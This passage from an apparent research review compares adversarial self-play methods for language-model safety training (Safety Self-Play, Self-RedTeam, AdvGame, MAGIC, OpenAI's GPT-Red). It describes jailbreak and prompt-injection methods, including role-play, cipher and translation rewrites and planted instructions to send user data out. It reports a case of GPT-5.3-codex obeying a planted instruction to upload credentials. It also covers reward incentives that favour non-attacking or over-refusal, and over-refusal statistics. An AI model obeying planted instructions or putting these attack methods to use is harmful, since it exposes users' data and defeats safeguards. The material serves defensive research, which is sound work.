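| Fictitious play | The average of all past strategies | Safety Self-Play's replay of old attacks |
| Double oracle and PSRO | A weighted mixture of past strategies | None |
| Magnetic mirror descent and Nash-MD | The current strategy, in a game with a penalty | Self-RedTeam's KL penalty |

Safety Self-Play implements only one side of fictitious play, because its defender trains against stored attacks from earlier versions of the attacker, but its attacker never trains against earlier versions of the defender. The store also holds only unresolved failures, so it doesn't represent the average past attacker.

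Self-RedTeam uses a form of both penalties in magnetic mirror descent, with clipping in place of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. But its reference policy stays fixed, and the penalty for moving away from that reference is weak ($\beta = 0.01$). It is unknown whether this is strong enough for training to reach an equilibrium, because the numbers in the toy game do not carry over to a language model.

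None of the guarantees covers either system. Fictitious play and double oracle need a best response at every round, which for the attacker would mean the best possible jailbreak. Even approximating a best response requires a complete reinforcement learning run. Their guarantees also apply to an average or mixture of past strategies, so a developer would have to keep many old models and pick one at random for each conversation. The proofs for magnetic mirror descent apply to the current policy, which is what a developer would release, but they assume accurate values for every action and a separate set of probabilities for each situation. All these methods also update each player's strategy without changing the other's, which is not possible with shared weights.

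Methods can still work where their proofs don't apply. Rudolph and colleagues compared algorithms across 7,000 training runs on five games, mostly versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have millions of situations but are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. Methods built on classical techniques (fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation) did no better than ordinary policy gradient methods, the family that includes Self-RedTeam's algorithm.

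This makes it harder to dismiss Self-RedTeam just because it lacks a population or a record of past opponents. Rudolph and colleagues argue that policy gradient methods share three useful features with magnetic mirror descent: both maximise reward, keep the policy from becoming too narrow, and control the size of each update. They also stress the importance of tuning. The settings that worked for magnetic mirror descent kept the policy more random than is usual when training a single agent, so a KL penalty chosen to keep text readable may be too weak to stop circling. None of the five games offers a range of moves close to the range of prompts a person could write.

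### What Safety Self-Play's reward curves measure

The most direct published evidence on whether a one-model safety system converges is a pair of graphs from Wang and colleagues. The attacker's and defender's rewards mirror each other and oscillate around 0.5 with no clear trend when the system trains without the store of past failures, but both drift upward when the store is added.

The two average rewards mirror each other because the reward formula makes the rewards in each game sum to one. When one average rises, the other must fall by the same amount, whether or not either role is learning. Some of the oscillation may be chance. With eight games per batch and responses equally likely to score 1 or 5, the average reward would typically vary by about 0.18 between batches even if the model never changed. The forgetting that Wang and colleagues suspect is also possible, but showing it would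 require testing later defenders on earlier attacks.

The level of the curves shows that training without the store was far from an equilibrium. Refusing everything earns the defender 1 in every game, so at equilibrium the defender must average 1 and the attacker 0. A defender that averages 0.5 could gain 0.5 by refusing everything, so by the formula above, its exploitability is at least $(1 - 0.5)/2 = 0.25$, half of the largest value possible in this game.

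The low attack success rates on Safety Self-Play's benchmarks are compatible with this. On Qwen2.5 7B, six standard attack methods each succeeded less than 6% of the time against the version without the store. An average reward of 0.5 corresponds to an average score of 3, which Wang and colleagues count as a successful attack. They don't say which model the curves come from, but if the others behaved similarly, an attacker trained alongside the defender was far more effective than any standard method. The benchmark results would then greatly understate how effective a tailored attack could be.

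The second graph needs a different explanation. The attacker's and defender's rewards sum to one, so both curves can rise only if they average over different sets of games. The attacker's curve most likely includes replayed goals and the defender's includes replayed attacks, each drawn from that role's own past failures.

Suppose half of the games averaged into each role's reward curve are new, with an average reward of 0.5 throughout, and the other half are replays, on which that role's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Both curves would then rise from 0.35 to 0.55 because each role got better at problems it had previously failed, even though neither role had improved relative to the other in new games.

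Even that could overstate the learning, because an item enters the store after a single bad result, and its next result will often be better by chance alone.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the store lets both roles improve "beyond a purely reactive, zero-sum interaction". Both can become more skilful, just as two chess players can both improve while still winning half their games against each other. But this improvement doesn't show up in their average reward against each other, and it isn't the same as approaching an equilibrium, where this attacker would earn nothing. Removing the store raised attack success rates on the benchmarks, which is better evidence that the store helps. A clearer graph would plot only new games, with separate lines for replayed goals and replayed attacks.

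Self-RedTeam's training curves look quite different. Its defender does poorly at first and then improves steadily, while the attacker wins less and less often. Possible reasons include its larger batches, its KL penalty and the fixed prompts that make up half of the defender's training. The curves are consistent with an approach to equilibrium, but they would look the same if the attacker had stopped finding new weaknesses.

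### Training a fresh attacker

A direct test would separate these two explanations. It estimates exploitability by looking for each role's best response to the finished model:

1. Freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, with separate weights and the same judge, until its success rate stops rising.
2. Repeat this from several starting points, because one run may miss a weakness that another finds.
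3. Train the same kind of attacker against the original model, to check that the method can find jailbreaks at all.
4. Freeze the finished attacker and train a new defender against it.

If the new attacker did much better than the one from self-play, the defender would have learned to resist that particular attacker without becoming safe in general. If the new defender did much better, the attacker would be far from equilibrium. Half the sum of the two improvements estimates the pair's exploitability. This estimate can only be too low, since a stronger search might find a better attacker or defender. Failure to find a jailbreak would therefore be evidence of safety but not proof, and the evidence would be stronger if more effort went into the search.

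Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this test. Liu and colleagues do train an attacker alone against a fixed defender, but they use it as a baseline to compare how varied the attacks are. Wang and colleagues try their trained attacker on other companies' models, which measures how well its attacks transfer but doesn't test their own defender.

The closest substitutes are Self-RedTeam's tests with attacks that adapt to their target. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly revises a prompt after reading the target's replies. AutoDAN repeatedly combines and alters the prompts that work best.

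| Model | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | AutoDAN, before | AutoDAN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% | 14.8% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 10.5% |

Self-play made all three models harder to attack, so the defender's training carries over to attackers it didn't train against. But general-purpose attack methods still succeeded against the trained models about 10% to 45% of the time, even though the defender gave harmless answers in nearly all of its games against its own attacker. A new attacker trained against one particular defender could succeed more often.

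The test would need little compute for models of this size, since training only an attacker should take no longer than a full Self-RedTeam run, which takes a few hours. Running it on both a one-model system and a matching system with separate weights would also show whether sharing weights makes the equilibrium harder to reach. Neither the symmetry argument nor the toy game can settle that question.

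## One model in both roles compared with two separate models

Using one model for both roles saves memory. Supporters of this approach also expect it to produce a better defender, because the attacker always has the same abilities as the defender and skill at attacking may carry over to defence. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who split Safety Self-Play's attacker and defender into two models and got a weaker defender. AdvGame and MAGIC, which train separate models, beat the single-model Self-RedTeam on most safety tests, but they also differ from it in many other ways.

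### What a second model costs

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common setup, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages kept by the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates. For models with 7 billion parameters, this gives the following totals in gigabytes:

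| | One model | Two models, trained together | Two models, trained in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| Gradients | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| Precise copies of the weights | 28 | 56 | 28 |
| Optimiser averages | 56 | 112 | 56 |
| Total | 112 | 224 | 126 |

A second model doubles the memory needed if both train at once. If they take turns, the frozen model needs only its weights in memory, and the program can move its other 84 GB to cheaper storage until its next turn. MAGIC trains in rounds, so it could run with only about an eighth more of this memory than a one-model system, but it would have to move data at every switch.

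The judge can require more memory than the second model. WildGuard, Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter judge, needs 14 GB to run. In its Llama experiments, AdvGame uses a 70-billion-parameter judge, which needs 140 GB, more than it takes to train a second 7-billion-parameter model.

Sharing weights saves less computing time than memory, because the shared model still has to generate every attack and every answer. Liu and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam as a drop-in replacement for ordinary safety training without significant overhead. Its full run on Qwen2.5 7B took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. AdvGame's runs used 16 H200s for up to 48 hours, or at most 768 GPU-hours. A second model of the same size could explain a doubling, so most of the gap must come from AdvGame's larger judge, longer training and extra outputs for each seed.

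A middle option is to give one base model two adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. If each adapter had 40 million parameters, the two together would need about 1.3 GB of training memory on top of the base model's 14 GB. Both roles would start with the same knowledge but would not share updates. Liu and colleagues count adapters among the compromises that earlier multi-agent systems made to save resources, and they train all of the model's weights instead.

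### An opponent with the same abilities

A model that plays itself has an opponent with the same size, knowledge and training history, but this does not keep the contest even. Self-RedTeam's defender ends up winning nearly every game against its own attacker.

Two separate models can also start out equal, as in AdvGame's Qwen experiments, where the attacker and defender both begin as copies of Qwen2.5 7B. Separate models can then keep pace with each other for a while. Wen and colleagues saved MAGIC's attackers and defenders at several stages of training and played them against one another on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early on, the defenders adapted quickly, and later attackers struggled to produce more effective attacks. The researchers interpret this as the game settling towards an equilibrium, but it could equally mean that the attacker could no longer come up with new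 attacks. This kind of test does show whether later defenders still resist earlier attackers, which reward curves alone cannot show.

Wang and colleagues favour using one model in both roles because they expect a model to find weaknesses specific to itself, but their tests of the trained attacker give some reason to doubt this. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with Safety Self-Play, then used the attacker's prompts against six other models. For comparison, they ran Jailbreak-R1, a dedicated attacker trained by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for variety.

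| Target | Safety Self-Play's attacker | Jailbreak-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini | 44.0% | 43.0% |

The two attackers score within 1.5 percentage points of each other on every target, and their variety scores are almost the same. Self-play therefore produced a strong attacker without a separate reward for variety. But many of the weaknesses it found were common to models from several companies, so a different model could probably have found them too. Finding common weaknesses still helps the defender, but it isn't a reason for the attacker to share the defender's weights.

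A simple experiment could separately test whether attack training directly improves defence. It would update the shared weights on the attacker's outputs alone and measure whether the defender becomes safer. If it did, skill would be transferring from attacking to defending. If the defender became less safe, that would suggest that when both roles are trained, the defender's training makes up for harm done by the attacker's.

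### Splitting Safety Self-Play into two models

In an ablation study, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker and defender separate models that still trained against each other. On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the success rate of the PAIR attack from 2.4% to 6.9%. The success rate of GCG, which uses the target's gradients to find a string of text to add to a request, rose from 1.7% to 5.8%. The success rate of TAP, which has a language model explore a branching tree of rewrites, rose from 1.4% to 6.3%.

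The direction was the same for all four models and all six attack methods. These are the average success rates across the six methods:

| Model | One model | One model, without the store of past failures | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 8B | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.5% | 9.4% | 11.3% |

Twenty-four results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance, especially as each is an average over three runs. Their cause is harder to determine, because the paper describes the two-model version in only two sentences and does not give its number of updates, its training data or what happened to the store.

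The size of the effect depends mostly on whether the two-model version kept the store. If it did, splitting the roles worsened the result on Qwen by 4.2 percentage points. If the researchers removed the store along with the shared model, the fair comparison is with the one-model system that also lacks a store. In that case, splitting the roles worsened the result by 1.1 points on Qwen and by 1.3 to 1.8 points on the other three models. Their wording suggests that they changed one component at a time, but they do not say so outright.

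The shared model's advantage may also come from more training. Its weights are updated on both attacks and answers, while a separate defender learns only from the answers. If both versions played the same number of games, the shared model trained on twice as many outputs as the separate defender and may have moved further from the starting model. In that case, a separate defender might catch up if it trained for longer.

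Refusals could also explain the result. Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals, so a defender can lower its attack success rate by refusing more often. The full Qwen system with shared weights refused 25.3% of the safe questions in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The ablation does not include this rate for the two-model version. If that version refused fewer safe questions, it would be more useful, and its apparent loss of safety could be partly due to refusing less often overall.

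The paper also gives inconsistent success rates for simple adaptive attacks, which adjust a fixed template to the target. Against the full system on Vicuna, the rate is 5.1% in the main results but 10.1% in the ablation. Against the two-model version, the rate is 14.6%, so that version does worse either way, but the gap could be 9.5 points or 4.5.

Most of the safety improvement came from the rest of the method, even if sharing one model caused the whole difference between the two versions. Without this training, these attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B 77.7% of the time on average. The two-model version reduced this to 6.2% and the one-model version to 2.0%, so training two models achieved about 94% of the full improvement. MART, an older system with separate models, averaged 12.9% in the same tests. Its 6.7-point gap from the newer two-model version is larger than the 4.2-point gap between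 the two-model and one-model versions.

A better test would start the one-model and two-model versions from the same model, with the same goals and the same store, and give the defender the same number of updates on its own answers. It would report refusals of harmless prompts alongside attack success. A third version, with two models and extra training for the defender, would show whether sharing helps only because it adds more updates.

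### How AdvGame trains two models

Paulus and colleagues argue for separating the roles because they expect shared weights to entangle the two objectives and to bias the kinds of attack the model tries. They also warn that training can settle on a useless solution in which the attacker refuses to write attacks.

AdvGame trains both models at the same time, using comparisons instead of scores. For each seed prompt, training goes through these steps:

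1. The attacker writes two versions of the prompt.
2. The judge discards any version that changes the seed's meaning.
3. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version, without seeing the seed.
4. The judge picks the better reply to each version, preferring deflection for harmful seeds and helpfulness for harmless ones.
5. The judge compares the two winning replies to decide which attack was better. For a harmful seed, the better attack is the one whose winning reply complies more.

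Because the last step uses only winning replies, the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. In experiments, this gave a small improvement.

To learn from comparisons, AdvGame uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). It assumes that each reply has a hidden reward $R$, and that the judge prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

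Two equally good replies each win half the time. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is the same for every reply to prompt $x$. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so nobody needs to know the rewards themselves. Putting the current model in place of $\pi^*$ and leaving out $C(x)$ gives an estimated reward, $\hat R(y)$. Training then minimises

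$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat R(y_w) - \hat R(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ the losing one. Before training, both estimates are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss falls only to about 0.63 with AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, so widening the gap further can still lower it considerably. The attacker uses the same formula, with prompts in place of replies.

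DPO can learn from text that a slightly different model wrote, which lets AdvGame generate its training text with a moving average of each model's recent weights. The averaging smooths out sudden changes in either player, and AdvGame also returns the averaged models at the end.

### AdvGame against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues compared the two systems on the same starting models, with GPT-4o judging the results. They also trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO, in which the judge scores each reply directly. Among their variants, this is the closest to Self-RedTeam. The main changes, by their account, are the separate weights and the rewards that are not zero-sum. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rates were:

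| Test | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame with GRPO | Full AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 31.7% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 25.3% |

HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks written by real users. Full AdvGame does better in every comparison except GCG, which often produces unreadable text that AdvGame was not designed to resist. It refuses slightly more harmless prompts, answering 94.4% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam.

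The GRPO version of AdvGame shows how much of this advantage could be due to separate weights. On PAIR, its lead over Self-RedTeam is about three-quarters as large as full AdvGame's. On HarmBench's prepared attacks, its lead is less than a sixth as large. On plain harmful requests from HarmBench, it does worse than Self-RedTeam, with 8.4% of requests succeeding compared with 3.8% for Self-RedTeam. These figures are an upper limit on the effect of separate weights, because the new rewards and the larger judge could account for some or all of the improvement.

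Changes to full AdvGame on Qwen point the same way:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker never learns to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Text comes from the current models, not the averaged ones | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

All four versions of AdvGame have separate weights. The one without averaged models does worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, so separate weights alone are not enough for a better result. A defender facing an attacker that learned only the output format still does much better than Self-RedTeam, so the comparisons and the averaging seem to matter more than a skilled opponent. The researchers did not test one shared model with all of AdvGame's other features.

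The comparison is reasonably fair on Qwen, where the AdvGame paper tested the models that Liu and colleagues had released. But the paper tuned AdvGame extensively and monitored it on 512 prompts from the disguised parts of WildJailbreak, which may give AdvGame an advantage on that benchmark.

The Llama comparison needs more caution. No Llama model trained with Self-RedTeam was available, so Paulus and colleagues trained one using the public code. That model's scores on general ability are similar to those of the abliterated copy of Llama. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the ordinary model scored 71.7, the abliterated one 59.8 and the Self-RedTeam one 60.9. The Self-RedTeam run probably started from the abliterated copy, though Paulus and colleagues do not say which model they used. AdvGame's defender started from the ordinary model and scored 71.8. AdvGame's large lead over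 Self-RedTeam on Llama in reasoning and conversation may therefore come from a better starting point.

The safety results on Llama are also more mixed. AdvGame lowered PAIR's success rate to 9.1%, compared with 23.7% for Self-RedTeam, but DAN succeeded more often against AdvGame (42.0%) than against Self-RedTeam (32.3%). Both refused many disguised harmless prompts, with AdvGame answering 69.9% of them and Self-RedTeam 72.8%.

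LifelongSA, which also uses separate models, alternates between freezing the attacker and freezing the defender, and trains each on its own successful outputs. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, its Llama 3 8B defender gave harmful answers to 0.1% of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks but answered only 11.2% of the disguised harmless prompts. AdvGame's over-refusal is far closer to Self-RedTeam's than to LifelongSA's, although AdvGame and LifelongSA both use separate models.

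According to Paulus and colleagues, WaltzRL trains a safety judge and a defender together, and the two cooperate instead of competing. Cooperation would not in itself push shared weights in opposite directions, so WaltzRL offers little evidence on whether an attacker should share weights with its target.

### How MAGIC prepares a specialist attacker

Wen and colleagues use a separate model for each role because they expect the opposite objectives to produce conflicting gradients in a shared model. Using two models also lets them prepare the attacker before the game begins without training the defender on the same material.

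The preparation is supervised training on worked examples. SorryBench, a safety benchmark, contains 440 plain harmful requests and 8,800 rewrites of them in 20 styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, ciphers and translation. It doesn't include the reasoning that leads from each request to its rewrite, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write it. They also added 20,000 harmless requests that another large model had rewritten to look suspicious.

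MAGIC's game then starts from 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds. The defender trains first, and the roles switch every 15 steps. Each player generates four outputs per prompt, and GRPO compares them. Training stopped at step 200 of a planned 300, and Self-RedTeam's also stopped at step 200. MAGIC uses no KL penalty, and its defender has neither a hidden reasoning section nor supervised examples.

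The published reward sizes are 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal. A safety guarantee based on these rewards requires the harm term to be larger, as it is here. But as the formula is written, the refusal term depends on the seed rather than the prompt the defender receives, and there is no reward for staying faithful to the seed. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender gets 0.5 for answering it properly and 1.5 for refusing it, so training favours an unnecessary refusal. The attacker gets −0.5 if the defender answers that question, compared with −1.5 for a real attack that the defender refuses, so against a strong defender it can get a higher reward by not attacking.

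In practice, this did not ruin the defender. On Qwen2.5 7B, it still answered 96.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, nearly as many as Self-RedTeam's 98.0%. It also had much lower attack success rates:

| Test on Qwen2.5 7B | Judge | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
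| HarmBench, prepared attacks | Qwen3Guard | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% |
| HarmBench, GCG | GPT-4o | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| HarmBench, PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| HarmBench, TAP | GPT-4o | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |

Qwen3Guard is also the judge MAGIC trained with, while Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard. This gives MAGIC an advantage in the first three rows. MAGIC's lead is smaller where GPT-4o is the judge, particularly for PAIR and TAP.

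Part of the change comes from using different attacks, but HarmBench's plain requests allow a closer comparison of the judges. On these requests, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of the untrained model's answers harmful, and GPT-4o rated 25.6% harmful. The judges differed much more on the trained models. Qwen3Guard rated 4.7% of Self-RedTeam's answers and 1.9% of MAGIC's harmful, while GPT-4o rated 19.4% and 13.4% harmful, which still puts MAGIC ahead by 6 percentage points. The two tests may have used different settings, so the judges may not be the cause of this gap. If they are, both systems learned to give answers that safety classifiers accept more readily than GPT-4o does.

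Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's results for Llama 3.1 8B from its paper, which reported that the model answered 93.6% of the disguised harmless prompts. The version that Paulus and colleagues trained answered only 72.8%. The method and the benchmark have the same names in both cases, but the gap is larger than many of the differences between competing methods. Comparing Llama results across these papers therefore gives little evidence about whether to train one model or two.

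### Using a stronger or less restricted attacker

Two of the proposed disadvantages of using one model in both roles concern the quality of the attacks. Safety training may make the shared model refuse to play the attacker, as happened when Self-RedTeam used Llama. A shared model can also practise only against attacks it can invent.

Using two models makes it easy to get an attacker that doesn't refuse to write attacks. AdvGame uses an abliterated copy of Llama as its attacker and the ordinary chat model as its defender. A one-model system that starts from the abliterated copy also avoids attacker refusals, but its defender has to relearn how to refuse. How often the attacker refuses depends on the starting model, though. Self-RedTeam's attackers almost never refused when they started from Qwen, so a developer using such a model would reduce attacker refusals very little by adding a second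 one.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting model's creativity limits the variety of Safety Self-Play's attacks. A separate attacker has limits too, but a developer can choose a better model for the role or train it on examples from elsewhere, as Wen and colleagues did with MAGIC. During the game, MAGIC's attacker began to combine techniques it had learned one at a time, such as wrapping a request in role-play and then translating it into French. An attacker can therefore go beyond its examples, although in this case the individual techniques came from them.

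The effect on the defender was not simply more safety. When Wen and colleagues skipped the preparation and used an ordinary chat model as the attacker, the results on Qwen2.5 7B changed as follows:

| | Prepared attacker | Unprepared attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to WildJailbreak's jailbreaks | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| Answers to its disguised harmless prompts | 96.8% | 87.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, general conversation | 33.2% | 28.2% |

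The defender that faced the weaker attacker was safer on this test and refused more. This may be because a prepared attacker writes more convincing harmless prompts, so its defender cannot treat every odd-looking request as dangerous. Paulus and colleagues similarly attribute AdvGame's over-refusal on Llama to an attacker too weak to write the difficult harmless prompts that the defender needed to practise on. If so, a stronger attacker may be most useful for teaching a model when not to refuse. AdvGame's attackers and defenders were about the same size, so its results do not show how much a far larger attacker would add.

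A developer could expose the defender in a one-model system to a wider range of attacks without training a second model. Self-RedTeam already gives its defender prompts that the attacker did not write, and a developer could replace some of them with attacks from a stronger model. Those attacks would not adapt to the defender unless the developer regularly generated new ones.

The developer could also train the shared model on MAGIC's worked examples, but would then be deliberately teaching a public-facing model 20 ways to disguise harmful requests.

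### Releasing a model that has learned to attack

A shared model can still write jailbreak attacks after training. Anyone with access to the model may be able to get it to do so with a suitable instruction. The Safety Self-Play paper includes its attacker instruction, and users of an openly released model could try as many variations as they liked.

An attacker that shares its weights with the defender can also be effective against other companies' models. In Safety Self-Play, one Qwen2.5 7B model plays both roles, and its attack prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 59.0% of the time. In the same comparison, PAIR, which needs no trained attacker, succeeded 30.5% of the time, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, succeeded 44.5% of the time. The target models date from around 2024, so these rates don't predict success against current models.

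Wang and colleagues do not report how well the original Qwen2.5 7B attacks with the same instruction, so it is unclear how much self-play added. If the original already succeeded half the time, releasing the trained version would add little risk, but if it succeeded 10% of the time, training would have turned a small chat model into a useful jailbreaking tool. The added risk also depends on what other attackers exist, and Jailbreak-R1 did about as well without self-play.

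Using separate models makes it easier to control the risk posed by a trained attacker. Given ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded against the original Qwen2.5 7B on 55.6% of requests. Paulus and colleagues recommend managing attack prompts, training records and attacker models in controlled settings for authorised testing. A developer with separate models can follow this advice and still release the defender, but releasing a shared model also releases the attacker.

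A separate defender can also write jailbreaks to some extent. PAIR works by asking a language model to write them, so models can already do this without special training. Self-play, however, rewards a shared model for doing it well and, in Self-RedTeam, penalises it for refusing. A developer could try to remove the attacker role afterwards by training the model to refuse the attacker's instruction. The developer would then need to test reworded instructions, because the model might refuse only the familiar wording, and check that the defender had not become less safe or more prone to refusing.

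Learning to attack might also change how a model behaves in ordinary conversations, for example by making it more willing to mislead people, but there is little evidence on this. After training with Safety Self-Play, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 84.8% to 78.0% on HumanEval, a programming test. The two-model version has no reported scores on these tests, so sharing one model may not be the cause. In the tests by Paulus and colleagues, Self-RedTeam barely changed Qwen's MMLU score, from 71.8% to 71.9%, which suggests that a shared model doesn't have to lose knowledge.

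None of these benchmarks would detect a greater willingness to deceive. Researchers could test for this by comparing three models on ordinary tasks where misleading the user would help the model succeed: the original model, a shared model after self-play, and a separate defender trained on the same prompts. If only the shared model became more deceptive, learning to attack would be the likely cause.

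## Self-play with separate models at production scale

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest documented run of online training between an attacker and defenders. It used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent commercial GPT-5 model. One model attacks and several others defend, with no weights shared between the roles. The training mainly targets prompt injection, especially through material that a model reads during a task, with jailbreaks as a secondary target. GPT-Red is therefore evidence about whether training against a learning attacker works at commercial scale, but not about whether one model should play both roles.

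OpenAI's earlier *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated search, also based on reinforcement learning, for attacks on the company's browser agent.

### How a game works

Wallace and colleagues build most of GPT-Red's games from tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email or repairing code. For each game, the program picks a task, a defender, a place to plant the attack and a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside server. The game then has five steps:

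1. The attacker reads the user's latest message and the text it may change, for example one search result.
2. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. After a trial it sometimes sees the defender's whole response, often with the probability the defender gave to each token.
3. It submits a final version. The program checks this against the rules and gives an invalid attack zero reward.
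4. The program plants a valid attack in the task, and the defender carries on from there.
5. The program scores both models and updates them. It discards the earlier trials.

The rules limit the attacker to material that an outsider could plausibly control. For instance, it may rewrite a web page but not the user's instruction file for the agent. Without this limit, the attacker could earn rewards for attacks that no real intruder could carry out, and the defender would waste training on them.

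Self-RedTeam's attacker gets no trials in which to test and revise an attack. Such trials make an attacker considerably stronger, even without training. A frozen attacker with a fixed number of queries succeeded more often when it tested and revised one attack than when it made separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

In one published game, the defender had instructions to report the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a short program that tested five versions of a misleading message five times each. Four versions fooled the defender every time and the other fooled it once, so GPT-Red submitted one of those four.

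### Rewards that are not exact opposites

In the indirect prompt-injection games, the attacker is rewarded when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender has to resist the attack and finish the user's task. If the defender ignores the planted instructions but fails the task, neither side wins, so the game is not zero-sum.

This prevents a defender from doing well by ignoring everything it reads, because it would fail its tasks. It also prevents an attacker from doing well just by confusing the defender, a problem that Paulus and colleagues raised with zero-sum rewards.

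A defender can also complete the user's task but fail to resist the attack. In one example, GPT-5.3-codex, an earlier OpenAI model, obeyed a planted instruction to upload the user's credentials, then correctly answered the user's question about Apple's accounts. A reward based only on finishing the task would have counted this as a success.

Other parts of the training are closer to zero-sum. In direct prompt injection, a user or other low-priority message tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. A program can usually check who won, and the rewards are often symmetric. In the jailbreak games, a judge grades how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this grade, and the defender tries to lower it.

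GPT-Red's jailbreak games also have two filters that Self-RedTeam lacks. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would tell the user little new. The other rejects conversations that a real user would be unlikely to have. Both would be useful in a one-model system. But GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, which are the part most like Self-RedTeam's game, than on its other tasks. It also had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages.

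### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary experiments, an attacker playing against a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was also learning. Adding more defenders, particularly ones robust to different kinds of attack, created an incentive for the attacker to find each defender's specific weaknesses.

Suppose an attack always works on one model and never on eight others. An attacker that faces only the first model can win every game with it. If the attacker faces all nine equally often, the same attack wins only one game in nine, so the attacker gains a lot by finding attacks that work on the other eight. Using nine defenders doesn't help against an attack that works on all of them, so variety among the defenders matters more than their number.

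To check whether the attacker was adapting to its opponents, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed on the other models, which is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks. But because the defenders were not learning, the test isolates the benefit of having varied defenders and provides little evidence about training all the models together. The paper gives no figures for the comparison with a single defender.

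The collapse suggests a risk for one-model systems, where the attacker's only opponent is the current version of itself. These systems do have other sources of variety, such as the thousands of different requests that Self-RedTeam's attacker has to rewrite. A developer could also let the shared model attack several older or unrelated models, though, as with GPT-Red, the population theory discussed earlier would not guarantee an equilibrium.

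### Learning attackers against frozen ones

The paper's most useful controlled experiment trains a defender, a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, against three kinds of attacker. In each game, the defender receives a high-priority instruction, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to make the defender break it. In the self-play version, the attacker starts from an internal model that OpenAI trained to be helpful without the usual safety refusals.

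| Attacker | Can test attacks on the defender? | Learns during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a prompt | No | No |
| Frozen model with a prompt and queries | Yes | No |
| Self-play attacker | Yes | Yes |

Wallace and colleagues measured robustness to direct prompt injection on held-out tests. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The researchers plot the scores without giving the numbers, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

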